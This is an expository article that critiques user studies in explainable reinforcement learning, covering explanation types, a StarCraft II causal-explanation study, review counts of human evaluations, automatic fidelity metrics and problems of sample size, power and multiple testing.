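# Weaknesses of user studies in explainable reinforcement learning

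## How explanations of agents are tested with people

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is a branch of machine learning that develops methods for showing people why a trained agent acts as it does. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a robot or a controller for traffic lights, and its decisions usually come from a neural network too large for anyone to read directly. A developer may want an explanation to find out why the agent failed, while someone who works alongside a robot may want to know when to rely on it and when to overrule it. The direct way to test whether an explanation helps either of them is a user study, an experiment in which participants see explanations and researchers record their answers, actions or ratings.

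### What there is to explain

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a *state*, which describes its current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

A small game, based on the illustrative "mini-world" in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025), shows how these fit together. A villager farms a field on a grid map, skeletons try to kill him, and the agent controls a soldier who protects him. The state consists of everyone's position and the layout of trees, water and bridges. The soldier can move one tile in any of four directions or attack. Suppose he earns 1 point for killing a skeleton and loses 10 if the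 villager dies (these numbers are invented). One skeleton stands next to him, and another is closing in on the villager.

Training pushes the agent towards the largest *return* rather than the largest next reward. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less. Because the skeletons' moves are uncertain, training aims for the largest *expected return*, the average over everything that could happen. Researchers write Q(s, a) for the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the soldier gains 1 point by attacking, but there is then an even chance that the other skeleton kills the villager two steps later. The expected return of attacking is 1 + 0.5 × 0.81 × (−10) = −3.05. If he goes north instead, he earns nothing for two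 steps and then kills the second skeleton, for an expected return of 0.81. So he goes north, and an onlooker sees him walk away from an enemy he could have hit.

Explaining that move differs from explaining the output of a classifier, a program that labels a single input. If a classifier labels a photo "cat", an explanation can point to the ears, because everything that led to the label is in the photo. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) observes that many XRL methods copy this set-up, with the state as the input and the action as the label. Such methods can show the immediate context of a decision, but they leave out the rewards the agent pursues, the effects of its actions on the environment and its behaviour over time. The reason for the soldier's move is that it prevents an event two steps later.

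An agent may take thousands of actions in one game, and Gyevnar and Towers doubt that someone who worked through hundreds of single-action explanations would grasp its larger plan. People can also ask about an agent's behavior over different stretches of time, from its next step north to its intention to cross the nearest bridge to its overall aim of protecting the villager. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 176 works that explain whole policies and 90 that explain single actions, but only 13 that explain a particular sequence of events.

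### The kinds of explanation

A *saliency map* is a picture of the state overlaid with a heat map that marks the parts that most influenced the action. A common method is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the agent's output changes, and repeat this across the image. In the soldier's case, the map might highlight the villager and the distant skeleton, but the viewer would still have to work out why they mattered.

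In *reward decomposition*, the designers split the reward into named parts before training. The agent learns a separate expected return for each part, and Q(s, a) is the sum of these returns. For the soldier, a bar chart would show attacking at +1 for kills and −4.05 for the villager's safety, and going north at +0.81 for kills and 0 for safety. A reader could then see that going north gives up 0.19 points on kills to avoid losing 4.05 on safety.

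A *policy summary* is a short selection of clips or states meant to convey how the agent behaves overall. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Amir and Amir, selects the moments where the choice of action matters most and adds some of what came before and after. It measures how much the choice matters by the gap between the best and worst Q-values. If the soldier had only the two options above, the gap would be 3.86, and the scene would be a good candidate for a clip.

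*Counterfactual explanations* show what would have made the agent act differently. In Gyevnar and Towers's example, the soldier would have had time to attack the nearest skeleton if the villager had been three tiles closer. Some methods generate an altered image of the game, while others play out an alternative course of action and compare the rewards.

*Causal explanations* connect an action to the agent's goal through a chain of effects, often shown as a graph. Many are presented to the user as plain-language sentences that a program generates by filling in a template. Other systems learn to produce plain-language explanations from ones that people wrote for the same kind of action. Milani and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations can sound plausible without reflecting how the agent reached its decision, and can create unfounded trust.

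### One study from recruitment to analysis

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019; published at AAAI 2020) was an early model for XRL user studies. It tested causal explanations of an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army and try to destroy their opponent's. Participants answered rating scales taken mostly from a 2018 set of measures by Hoffman and colleagues, and *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) used the same scales with its own participants.

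The agent played a reduced version of the game with four actions and nine state variables. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the actions were building a supply depot, building barracks, training offensive units and attacking, and the variables included the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and destroyed enemy units. Madumal and colleagues drew a graph by hand showing which variables affect which others, with an action attached to each link, and estimated the strength of the links by regression while the agent trained.

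To answer "why build a supply depot?", the program follows the chain from that action to the rewards. More depots lead to more of the agent's own units, which lead to more destroyed enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the program keeps only the first and last links. To answer "why not build barracks?", it computes a chain for each of the two actions and reports only where they differ. In the published example, the agent had one depot and the best number according to the model was three, so the program answered that more depots were better for the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

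The team hypothesized in advance that causal explanations lead to a better understanding of the agent's strategy and that better understanding promotes trust. They recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and gave each $8.50 for about 40 minutes. Participants were 19 to 59 years old and rated their experience with StarCraft II at 2.02 out of 5 on average.

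The researchers assigned 30 participants to each of four conditions. This is a *between-subjects* design, in which each participant sees one condition and researchers compare different groups of people. In a *within-subjects* design, such as the crossover that Zhang and colleagues used, each participant goes through several conditions and researchers compare each person's own results. This removes much of the noise from differences between people, but something learned in the first condition can carry over into the second, so researchers usually vary the order.

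The experiment had four phases. In the first, participants watched five clips of play to learn to distinguish the agent's actions. In the second, they watched five 15-second clips, and after each one those in the explanation conditions could ask as many "why" or "why not" questions as they liked. They received a text and the relevant part of the graph in reply, and then filled in a satisfaction scale. In the third, the test phase, participants watched eight new 10-second clips and chose from a short list what the agent would do next. Four clips followed a causal chain from the earlier phase with different values, and four required participants to combine chains. In the fourth, they filled in a trust questionnaire. The team turned away anyone who could not identify the agent's actions, and dropped people who had spent only seconds on the material or had typed gibberish when asked to justify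 a prediction.

The prediction test is an *objective measure*, a score based on what participants do. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" 1 and a wrong answer 0, for a maximum of 16. The satisfaction and trust scales are *self-reports*, in which participants rate the explanation or their own state of mind from 1 to 5.

| Condition | What participants received besides the video | Mean score (of 16) |
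|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal | Causal text and graph | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | The same, with the graph broken down into atomic actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | Text and graph naming a variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| No explanation | Nothing | 8.53 |

Groups of people differ by chance, so researchers calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conditions had no real effect. By convention, a result is *statistically significant* when p is below 0.05. An analysis of variance, which compares several group means at once, gave p = 0.003. The team then compared the conditions in pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons. The abstract causal explanations did better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). These two p-values come from the paper's table;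 its text swaps them.

The gain over no explanation was 2.4 points, or a little more than one extra correct answer out of eight. The group that had only watched the video averaged 8.53, only slightly above the 8 points a participant would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

A *null result* is an outcome in which the difference between conditions is not significant. The detailed causal explanations produced one, scoring 1.67 points higher than no explanation (p = 0.097, 95% interval about −0.2 to 3.5). The data are consistent with these explanations having no effect, but also with their helping more than the abstract version appeared to. A null result therefore does not show that two conditions are equal, and how much it can rule out depends heavily on the number of participants.

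The self-reports were less favourable to causal explanations than the prediction results. Participants rated the abstract causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail than the relevant-variable ones. Compared with no explanation, they scored significantly higher only on sufficient detail. Neither comparison was significant on the item about understanding, which the prediction test was supposed to measure. There were also no significant differences on the four trust items (confident, predictable, reliable, safe), although the paper's opening summary lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations did better. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy StarCraft II player, but the study's design cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

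### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

The value of a result like this depends on how close the test is to the explanation's intended use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation, and XRL researchers still use its terms.

*Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real task or a shortened version of it. To test an explanation meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers have doctors use it in diagnosis and count the errors found or diagnoses improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well an explanation written by a human helps other people do the same task. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but costs the most, because experts are scarce and expensive.

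*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. This level suits general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best under time pressure.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features a model uses, and optimise for it or use it to make comparisons. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, but also accept it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

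Madumal and colleagues worked at two of these levels. They first measured by computer how often their causal model correctly predicted the agent's next action. Its accuracy was up to 94.7% in StarCraft II and about 57% in BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot. They then ran a human-grounded study, in which lay participants did a simplified prediction task. Participants who had studied the abstract causal explanations got about 68% of their predictions right. The two tests differ in format, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that people can study explanations from a model that predicts an agent almost perfectly and still not predict the agent as well themselves.

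In the standard task, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it, participants can see the explanation while they predict. In the StarCraft II study, participants made predictions about new clips after the explanations had been removed, which tests what they had learned about the agent rather than whether they could find the answer in the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers point out that if the visible explanation contains the next action, predicting that action measures very little.

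The StarCraft II study was careful by the standards of its time, but it still shows where a user study can go wrong. It had 30 people per condition, which left wide intervals around the differences. The game was cut down to four actions. Participants guessed the next move in ten-second clips and also gave ratings, which did not always agree with their scores. The group without explanations had less to read and look at than the causal groups, so some of its lower results may have nothing to do with causal content. The participants were paid online workers, most of them with little experience of StarCraft II, who had no stake in whether the agent won.

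## How few explanation methods are tested with people

The StarCraft II study had faults, but most XRL papers report no study with people. In three reviews, the share of papers that do ranged from under a quarter to about a third.

### What the reviews counted

*Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) reports that 17 of the 25 papers it reviewed did not test their work with users. That leaves 8, but the same passage names nine papers that had participants, so the count may be off by one. Wells and Bednarz searched four digital libraries for papers that combined "reinforcement learning" with terms such as "explainable", "visual analytics" and "human in the loop". The search returned 520 results. They kept 20 after removing duplicates and reading the abstracts and then the full texts, and found 5 more by following references.

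Milani and colleagues started from 92 published papers that state explainability or interpretability as a goal and deal with a single agent. From these they picked what they call a representative sample of 49, without giving a rule for the choice. Twelve of the 49 include user studies.

Saulières ran the broadest search. To find papers published through 2024, he collected those in 12 earlier surveys, followed their citations and searched Google Scholar. Of the 238 papers directly about XRL, 55 included a user study. He also reports that 55 papers compare their explanations with those of other XRL methods. The matching numbers may be a coincidence or a mistake.

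| Review | Years of the papers | Papers counted | With a user study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and Bednarz | 2017–2019 | 25 | 8 (or 9) | 32% (or 36%) |
| Milani and colleagues | 2016–2021 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Saulières | up to 2024 | 238 | 55 | 23% |

The figures in the table are too rough to establish the apparent fall in the share of methods tested with people. If the 25 papers in the earliest review were a random sample of a larger literature, the true share could lie between about 17% and 52%. The reviews also overlap, since Saulières drew on the review by Wells and Bednarz and on a later version of the one by Milani and colleagues. Each total pools several years, so none of them shows changes from year to year. The safest reading is that the number of tested methods has grown along with the field and the share has not visibly risen.

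The reviews also calculate their shares from different sets of papers. Wells and Bednarz left out extended abstracts and other short papers, while the works Saulières discusses include preprints and a master's thesis. Six of Wells and Bednarz's 25 papers mainly set out a theory or model, and one of these had no working system to test. Bekkemoen (2023), *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, uses a stricter selection, covering 189 peer-reviewed studies and omitting any in which explainability is only a by-product. Its appendix lists each study's environment or task and whether it included a user study, so a reader could recount the user studies under a single rule.

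### What a total hides

These counts record only whether a study took place, so a test with a few people counts as much as one with hundreds. Among the papers Wells and Bednarz reviewed, one tested DQNViz, a tool for inspecting agents that play the Atari game *Breakout*, with three deep-learning experts who had helped to develop it. Another recruited 191 people online and asked them which of several routes a self-driving car would take. Three of the nine papers that reported user tests left out basic details such as how many people took part, where they came from or whether they knew any machine learning.

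The counts also give questionnaires the same weight as tests of understanding. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists user studies under "qualitative evaluation". Its examples include a survey of 31 students who watched saliency videos of Atari games and a questionnaire about StateMask, a method that adds a coloured bar to each frame of a game to show how important that moment was. Milani and colleagues object to relying on opinion alone, because people can believe an explanation is useful when it is not.

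The 23% includes papers even if their studies found no benefit, so the share of methods with good evidence that they help someone must be lower. No review has measured that share.

### Is explainable AI in general any better?

The most quoted figure for the wider field is far lower, at 0.7%. It comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), who worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a database of publications. They found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained phrases such as "human feedback" or "end-user evaluation". They read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the original 18,254 had tested an explanation with people.

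That percentage is correct only if none of the roughly 18,000 papers the team did not read included a human test, which is hard to believe. The search pairs "human" or "user" with words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not with "study", so it would miss an abstract that describes its human test only as a "user study". Suh and colleagues concede that their criteria may be off, but reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%.

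Reviewers who read the papers themselves get higher figures. According to Suh and colleagues, Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated explanations with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. But an older review by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. One in five is close to the 23% for XRL, so researchers who explain agents seem to test about as often as those who explain classifiers. Most of the gap between 0.7% and 20% probably comes from how people counted.

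### The case for measuring without people

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) defend testing explanation methods without people. Their paper, *XRL-Bench*, presents a software package that scores the methods automatically. They argue that user studies take time and staff, and that the results depend on the testers' skill. They also warn that people favour simple explanations, so relying too heavily on human judgement may reward an explanation for being persuasive.

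XRL-Bench covers methods that score each feature of a state by its influence on the action. Four of its five measures assess *fidelity*, which is how well the explanation matches what drives the agent.

Two of the fidelity measures work by replacing features with zeros and running the policy again. Suppose an explanation of the soldier's move in the villager game ranks the distant skeleton's position as the most important feature. If the soldier attacks instead of going north when that position is set to zero, the explanation was right that the feature mattered. Replacing the lowest-ranked features with zeros should not change his move.

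The other two add a little random noise to the features and record the average change in the network's output, |f(x) − f(x′)|, where f is the agent's network, x the original state and x′ the noisy one. The change should be large when noise is added to important features and small when it is added to the rest.

The fifth measure is for *stability*. It divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the state and takes the largest ratio among nearby states. A high value means two almost identical states can get very different explanations.

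Xiong and colleagues scored seven methods in four games whose states are lists of numbers, and five of the seven in two games with images. The rankings depend heavily on which of their four fidelity measures is used. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the team's own method, TabularSHAP, came first of seven on both blanking measures and fifth on both noise measures. An established method, TabularLIME, came fifth on blanking and first on noise. Xiong and colleagues blame TabularSHAP's middling results on the noise technique, which they say lacks a solid theoretical basis. They may be right, but that would undermine two of their four measures. To choose between the measures, one would need an outside standard, such as which ranking helps an engineer find a fault.

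A perfect fidelity score would not show that anyone understood the explanation. In *Dunk City Dynasty*, a basketball game in XRL-Bench, the state consists of 520 numbers. A program could rank all 520 correctly and produce a list that no engineer can use. The StarCraft II study suggested that people can study explanations from an accurate model and still predict the agent much less well than the model does. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, whose sender has to confirm that it arrived and that the receiver understood it. In response to the complaint that testers are biased or unrepresentative, they point out that researchers use standard machine learning datasets despite the same defects.

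The worry about persuasion applies mainly to studies in which people rate explanations. Xiong and colleagues class every evaluation with people as "subjective", including the share of an agent's decisions that testers predict correctly. But a participant who is convinced by a false explanation and then predicts the wrong action still gets the prediction wrong, so researchers can address the worry by measuring what people can do with an explanation. XRL-Bench also lacks the prior experiments with people that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend, so its results can't show whether a better fidelity score means better understanding.

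In a more recent paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) argue for automatic measures. They describe XRL as "mostly based on user studies", which the review counts contradict. Their point about comparability is stronger, since a user study's results for one audience may not carry over to another. They propose extracting logical rules from an agent's behaviour and scoring, for example, how well the rules match what the agent does and how far two sets of rules differ. Developers can use these scores to follow how a policy changes in training, and Veronese and colleagues offer them as a complement to human judgements.

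XRL-Bench's best evidence that an explanation was useful comes from engineers working on NetEase's bots for the combat game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. The bots kept attacking twice before using a special skill, while expert players attack once. According to TabularSHAP, the main reason was that the bots' input listed the skill as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a programming bug: after an attack, the game did not register that the bot was still on the ground. After they fixed it, the bots learned the expert move. The engineers were real users doing a real task, but this is a single case, and nobody measured how long they would have taken without the explanation.

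### What a study costs, and why teams skip it

Participants' pay in online studies is unlikely to be the reason why three in four XRL papers contain no user study. Madumal and colleagues paid their participants $1,020 in total, not counting the recruiting website's fees and any payments to people whose data they dropped. At the same rate, paying the 191 people in the self-driving study would have cost about $1,600. Few research groups that can afford to train agents would find these sums prohibitive.

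The other costs are harder to estimate. Researchers have to design the tasks, build an interface that shows the explanations, run a pilot study and analyse the results, and a team trained in machine learning may have little experience of any of this. Suh and colleagues found a number of papers that tested with only two or three domain experts, and they acknowledge that experts who are not already working on the tool are hard to find. Cost is therefore a fair reason not to test with doctors or pilots, but a weak reason to skip a first study with lay people.

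Many teams also seem to think that their method does not need testing with people. Of the 237 on-topic papers that Suh and colleagues read, 109 contained no human evaluation, even though each had phrases about one in its title or abstract. Some of these papers claimed that the method was explainable by design. Others trained a model on data from people, or compared its output with human labels, but did not test it with people. Many argued that an explanation is obviously clear because it is short or in plain language.

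XRL researchers can easily assume that their explanations are understandable without testing them, because so much of the field consists of policies in a supposedly readable form. Saulières lists 88 works that represent policies as decision trees, rules, graphs, equations or short programs, either learning them directly or using them to imitate a neural network. One of the papers in Wells and Bednarz's review describes its output as "human readable source code", but its developers had not tested how well people could read it. Familiarity with a method makes its developers poor judges of its readability. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which domain experts were far too confident that they understood explanation methods they had helped to create.

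Some papers do not need a user study. Suh and colleagues accept that when scientists use explanations to discover a principle, other experts can check the principle directly, but they consider such cases a small minority.

Habit probably explains much of what remains. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's 2017 review was a well-known call for testing explanations with people, and 11 of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues collected cite it. Five of those 11 had no human evaluation, about the same proportion as in the rest of the collection. Suh and colleagues want peer reviewers to push back when a paper claims explainability with little or no evidence. That would probably do more than another call for testing, since these five teams had evidently come across the 2017 review and published without a test anyway.

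## Small samples

User studies often have too few participants to detect anything but a large effect. The StarCraft II study had 30 people per condition, and some studies from 2026 have fewer than 15. A study of this size will usually miss a modest benefit, and if it does detect one, it will overestimate the size of the benefit.

### How many people a study needs

Whether a study can detect an effect depends on how large the effect is compared with the ordinary differences between people. The most common measure of this is Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If scores in a game have a standard deviation of 20 points and explanations raise the mean by 10, d is 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

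*Statistical power* is the probability that a study gets a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing the effect.

Suppose a study compares two groups of n people. Chance makes the observed d vary from one study to the next, and it spreads around the true d with a standard error of √(2/n). A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed d is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. For 80% of studies to pass that line, the true d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So d must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the number of people per group:

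n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

A study needs 64 people per group to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5), 26 for a large one (d = 0.8) and 394 for a small one (d = 0.2). Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the sample needed.

A within-subjects design needs far fewer people. If people's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5 and nothing carries over from the first condition to the second, about 34 people in total are enough to detect a d of 0.5, compared with 128 in a two-group study.

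### What happens when a study is too small

If an explanation helps with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.3, and a study tests it on 20 people per group, the standard error of the estimated effect is √(2/20), or about 0.32. Power is only about 15%, so roughly six out of seven such studies will fail to find a statistically significant effect.

The seventh study, which does reach significance, overestimates the effect. With 20 people per group, only an observed d of about 0.64 or more is significant, so every significant result in the right direction is more than double the true effect. These results average about 0.8. A reader who sees only the successful study will mistake a small-to-medium effect for a large one, and a second team that plans its sample around the published figure will recruit 26 people per group when it needs 176. At the StarCraft II study's rate of $8.50 per person, the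 352 participants needed for two groups would cost about $3,000.

Small samples also produce contradictory results. If two teams independently run the same study of a real effect, each with power p, the probability that only one of them gets a significant result is 2p(1 − p).

| Power of each study | Both significant | They disagree | Neither significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 26% | 72% |
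| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Even at the recommended 80% statistical power, if two identical studies test a real effect, there is almost a one-in-three chance that only one will detect it. At 15% power, a team that finds a real effect should expect an exact repeat of its study to miss it 85% of the time.

Two studies can seem to disagree only because one result is labelled significant and the other is not. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, an article on the replication of research, points out that two studies with the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of 0.05 because their sample sizes differ. *On p-Values and Statistical Significance* gives an example of two drug trials that both found a 30% lower risk of death, although only one result was significant. These trials do not contradict each other. When two XRL studies seem to conflict, it is therefore best to start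 by comparing their estimates and the uncertainty around them.

### A cooking game with 38 players

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tests whether an agent that announces its intentions is a better teammate. A person and an agent cook and serve soup together in the game Overcooked-AI. The agent's "manager" network picks one of twelve subtasks, such as fetching an onion, and its "worker" network makes the moves. Since the subtasks have readable names, a template can turn the manager's choice into a sentence.

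One group read explanations at the bottom of the screen, another heard a computer voice speak them, and a control group received none. Everyone played four 80-second sessions.

Fernandes and Sardinha aimed for 30 participants. They based this on similar studies, including one by Paleja and colleagues on teaming in Minecraft, and on how many people they could recruit. They also expected large effects because the explanations were so noticeable. These are weak grounds for a sample size. The earlier sample sizes reflect what other teams could manage, and may have been too small themselves. People can notice an explanation without playing much better or worse because of it.

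They recruited 41 people, mostly through university emails and social media, and kept 38, with 14 in the control group, 14 in the text group and 10 in the audio group. They assigned people in blocks of six, two to each condition, so no group could have started with more than 14. If they followed this procedure, all three people they dropped were in the audio group. That would be almost a quarter of the group, which weakens the comparison because the people who remained may differ from those they dropped.

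The control group averaged 125 points, and the two explanation groups combined averaged 114 (d = −0.51, p = 0.136). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 25 points worse with explanations to about 4 points better.

Fernandes and Sardinha put more weight on how quickly players improved. Scores rose by 4.6 points per session in the control group, 8.0 with text and 11.2 with audio. The difference between the control group and the two explanation groups combined had d = 0.59 and p = 0.087. They suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But the explanation groups also scored lower overall. Straight lines fitted to the reported averages put them about 18 points behind the control group in the first session and 4 points behind in the last. These groups may have learned faster, but they may also have been distracted by the messages until they got used to them, or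 have had weaker players to begin with. With groups this small, chance could produce the whole pattern.

After the experiment, they calculated that their sample gave 80% power to detect a d of 0.86 or more between control and explanations. For unequal groups, the formula uses 1/14 + 1/24 in place of 2/n, and the exact two-sided answer is about 0.97. A one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction only and replaces 1.96 with 1.64, gives about 0.85. They therefore probably used a one-sided test, although they do not say so and report two-sided p-values for these comparisons. Their figure for text against audio, 1.12, matches neither version (1.06 one-sided, 1.21 two-sided). These discrepancies do not affect their main conclusion that the study was too small for medium effects and should count as exploratory. If the true d were 0.59, they would have needed about 46 people in each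 of two groups.

One result did reach significance. On a 1-to-7 scale of how strong a bond people feel with the agent, the audio group averaged 3.23, the text group 4.26 and the control group 4.65 (p = 0.003). Fernandes and Sardinha think people hear a spoken announcement as a promise, which this agent cannot keep because its manager chooses again at every time step and the choice often changes. One listener complained that he and the agent never became more synchronized and that it blocked him more with each session. The voices may also have lowered the audio group's score, since each participant's browser supplied its own and some may have sounded worse than others.

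The gap between the audio and control groups is about 1.75 standard deviations. This is probably an overestimate, as in the example with 20 people per group, because a difference between groups of 14 and 10 has to be at least 0.86 standard deviations to be significant. Spoken messages plausibly damaged the bond, but the study gives little evidence of how much.

### How to show that there is no effect

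Fernandes and Sardinha also treat non-significant differences as evidence of no difference. They describe the scores of text and audio players as equivalent, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 17 points in favour of text to 23 in favour of audio. They also conclude that text explanations do not measurably weaken the bond, because the text and control groups did not differ significantly. But the text group's bond score could be anywhere from 0.4 points above the control group's to 1.2 points below it, and a 1.2-point drop would be close to the 1.4 points that separated the audio group from the control group.

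Researchers who want to support a claim of "no effect" can use an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then run two one-sided tests, one to check that the true difference is above the negative margin and one to check that it is below the positive margin. If both tests are significant at 5%, they can treat the difference as too small to matter. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative and positive margins. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data, since otherwise they could choose one wide enough to contain the interval.

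Suppose 10 points is the smallest difference that matters in Overcooked. The 90% interval for explanations against control runs from about −23 to +1. It extends well below −10, so the study does not rule out that explanations lower scores by 10 points or more. The whole interval lies below +10, which is evidence against a benefit that large. A null result can therefore count against a benefit while leaving harm possible, and a reader cannot tell this from "p = 0.136" alone.

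Equivalence tests need large samples. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires about 70 people per group for a margin of 0.5 standard deviations and about 190 for a margin of 0.3. A study with 14 people per group has almost no chance of showing that two conditions are equivalent, however similar they are.

### Many measures and repeated answers

User studies in XRL tend to collect many ratings from each person, and every additional test increases the chance of a false positive. If an explanation has no effect, the chance that at least one of seven independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. With 13 tests it is 49%. Ratings by the same person tend to be correlated, so the actual chance is usually lower, but still well above 5%.

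The simplest remedy for multiple testing, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Fernandes and Sardinha applied it to the 13 rating scales in their questionnaires. This lowered the threshold to 0.0038, which the result for the bond barely passed. At that threshold, a study needs about 75% more people to keep the same power, so the correction makes small samples more of a problem.

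In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarize and explain the behavior of teams of agents that each act on their own local view. The first of their two user studies compared their summaries, which combine the whole team's tasks in one plan, with separate graphs for each agent. Twenty people used both and answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the summaries and 3.1 with the graphs (p ≤ 0.01). They also rated both on seven qualities, such as satisfaction and trustworthiness, and only completeness differed significantly (p ≤ 0.04). Boggess and colleagues mention no correction for multiple tests, and the Bonferroni threshold for seven tests is 0.007, so this one difference could easily be chance.

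In a second study, 21 people compared a new method's answers to questions such as "when do these agents do this task?" with those of an older method. All seven ratings favoured the new method, and going by the reported test statistics, five of them would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The differences in correct answers were more than two standard deviations for each type of question, and a small within-subjects study is enough to detect effects this large.

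A related mistake is to treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people. If someone is good at the task, all of their answers are likely to be right, so their fourth answer adds less information than a new participant's first. If n people each give m answers, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the nm answers are worth only nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, four answers from each of 70 people are worth about 147 independent answers rather than 280.

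Sample size matters for *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), which had 70 participants. The study's agent follows odd coffee recipes in a simple grid world, and the researchers altered that world so that the agent would fail. All participants saw videos and snapshots of four failures and had to work out what had changed. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw generated images of what the agent had expected to find. They got 65% of the answers right, compared with 27% in the control group of 33.

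Singh and colleagues report p < 0.00001 for the four tasks combined. Pooling all 280 answers gives their odds ratio of 5.12, so the test behind the p-value treats the answers as independent. The true evidence is weaker, but the conclusion still holds. Even if each person's four answers counted as one, the p-value would be about 0.001. The tests for single tasks don't have this problem because each person contributes one answer, and all four remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

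Singh and colleagues' choice of one-sided tests makes more difference. On the hardest task, 10 of the 37 people with explanations and 1 of the 33 without were right. The reported p-value of 0.0057 is one-sided, and a two-sided test gives 0.0074. The p-values for completion times are also one-sided. If they tested trust in the same way, the reported p of 0.034 would be about 0.07 in a two-sided test, and the increase in trust would no longer be significant. One-sided tests are defensible when researchers predict the direction in advance, as Singh and colleagues did, but readers need to know about them, especially since explanations can also make things worse.

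### How large the groups are

A study with many participants can still have small groups. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) recruited 270 people, more than twice as many as the StarCraft II study, but split them across nine conditions with 30 people each. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. One type of explanation gave estimates of risk and expected reward at particular moments, another showed a graph of the agent's whole strategy, and the paper's own method, also called xSRL, combined the two. The nine conditions paired each type of explanation with each of three ways of making the agent safer.

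Participants had to predict the agent's action in a risky state, give the reason for it and say whether the agent would succeed. For agents with a safety mechanism, they were right 77.4% of the time with xSRL, 73.7% with the graph alone and 68.9% with the momentary estimates. For agents without one, they were right 60.4% of the time with either xSRL or the graph, and 48.1% with the momentary estimates. Shefin and colleagues conclude that these results confirm their hypothesis that combining the graph and the estimates works best.

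The main text of the xSRL paper contains no significance tests, but readers can do a rough one. For each type of explanation, 90 participants answered three questions about a safe agent, for a total of 270 answers. Those with xSRL got 209 right and those with the graph got 199. Even if all the answers were independent, a gap of ten would give a p-value of about 0.3. The evidence that xSRL beats the momentary estimates is stronger, particularly for unsafe agents. But the tie for unsafe agents and the small gap for safe ones give no good reason to think xSRL improves on the graph, the team's own earlier method.

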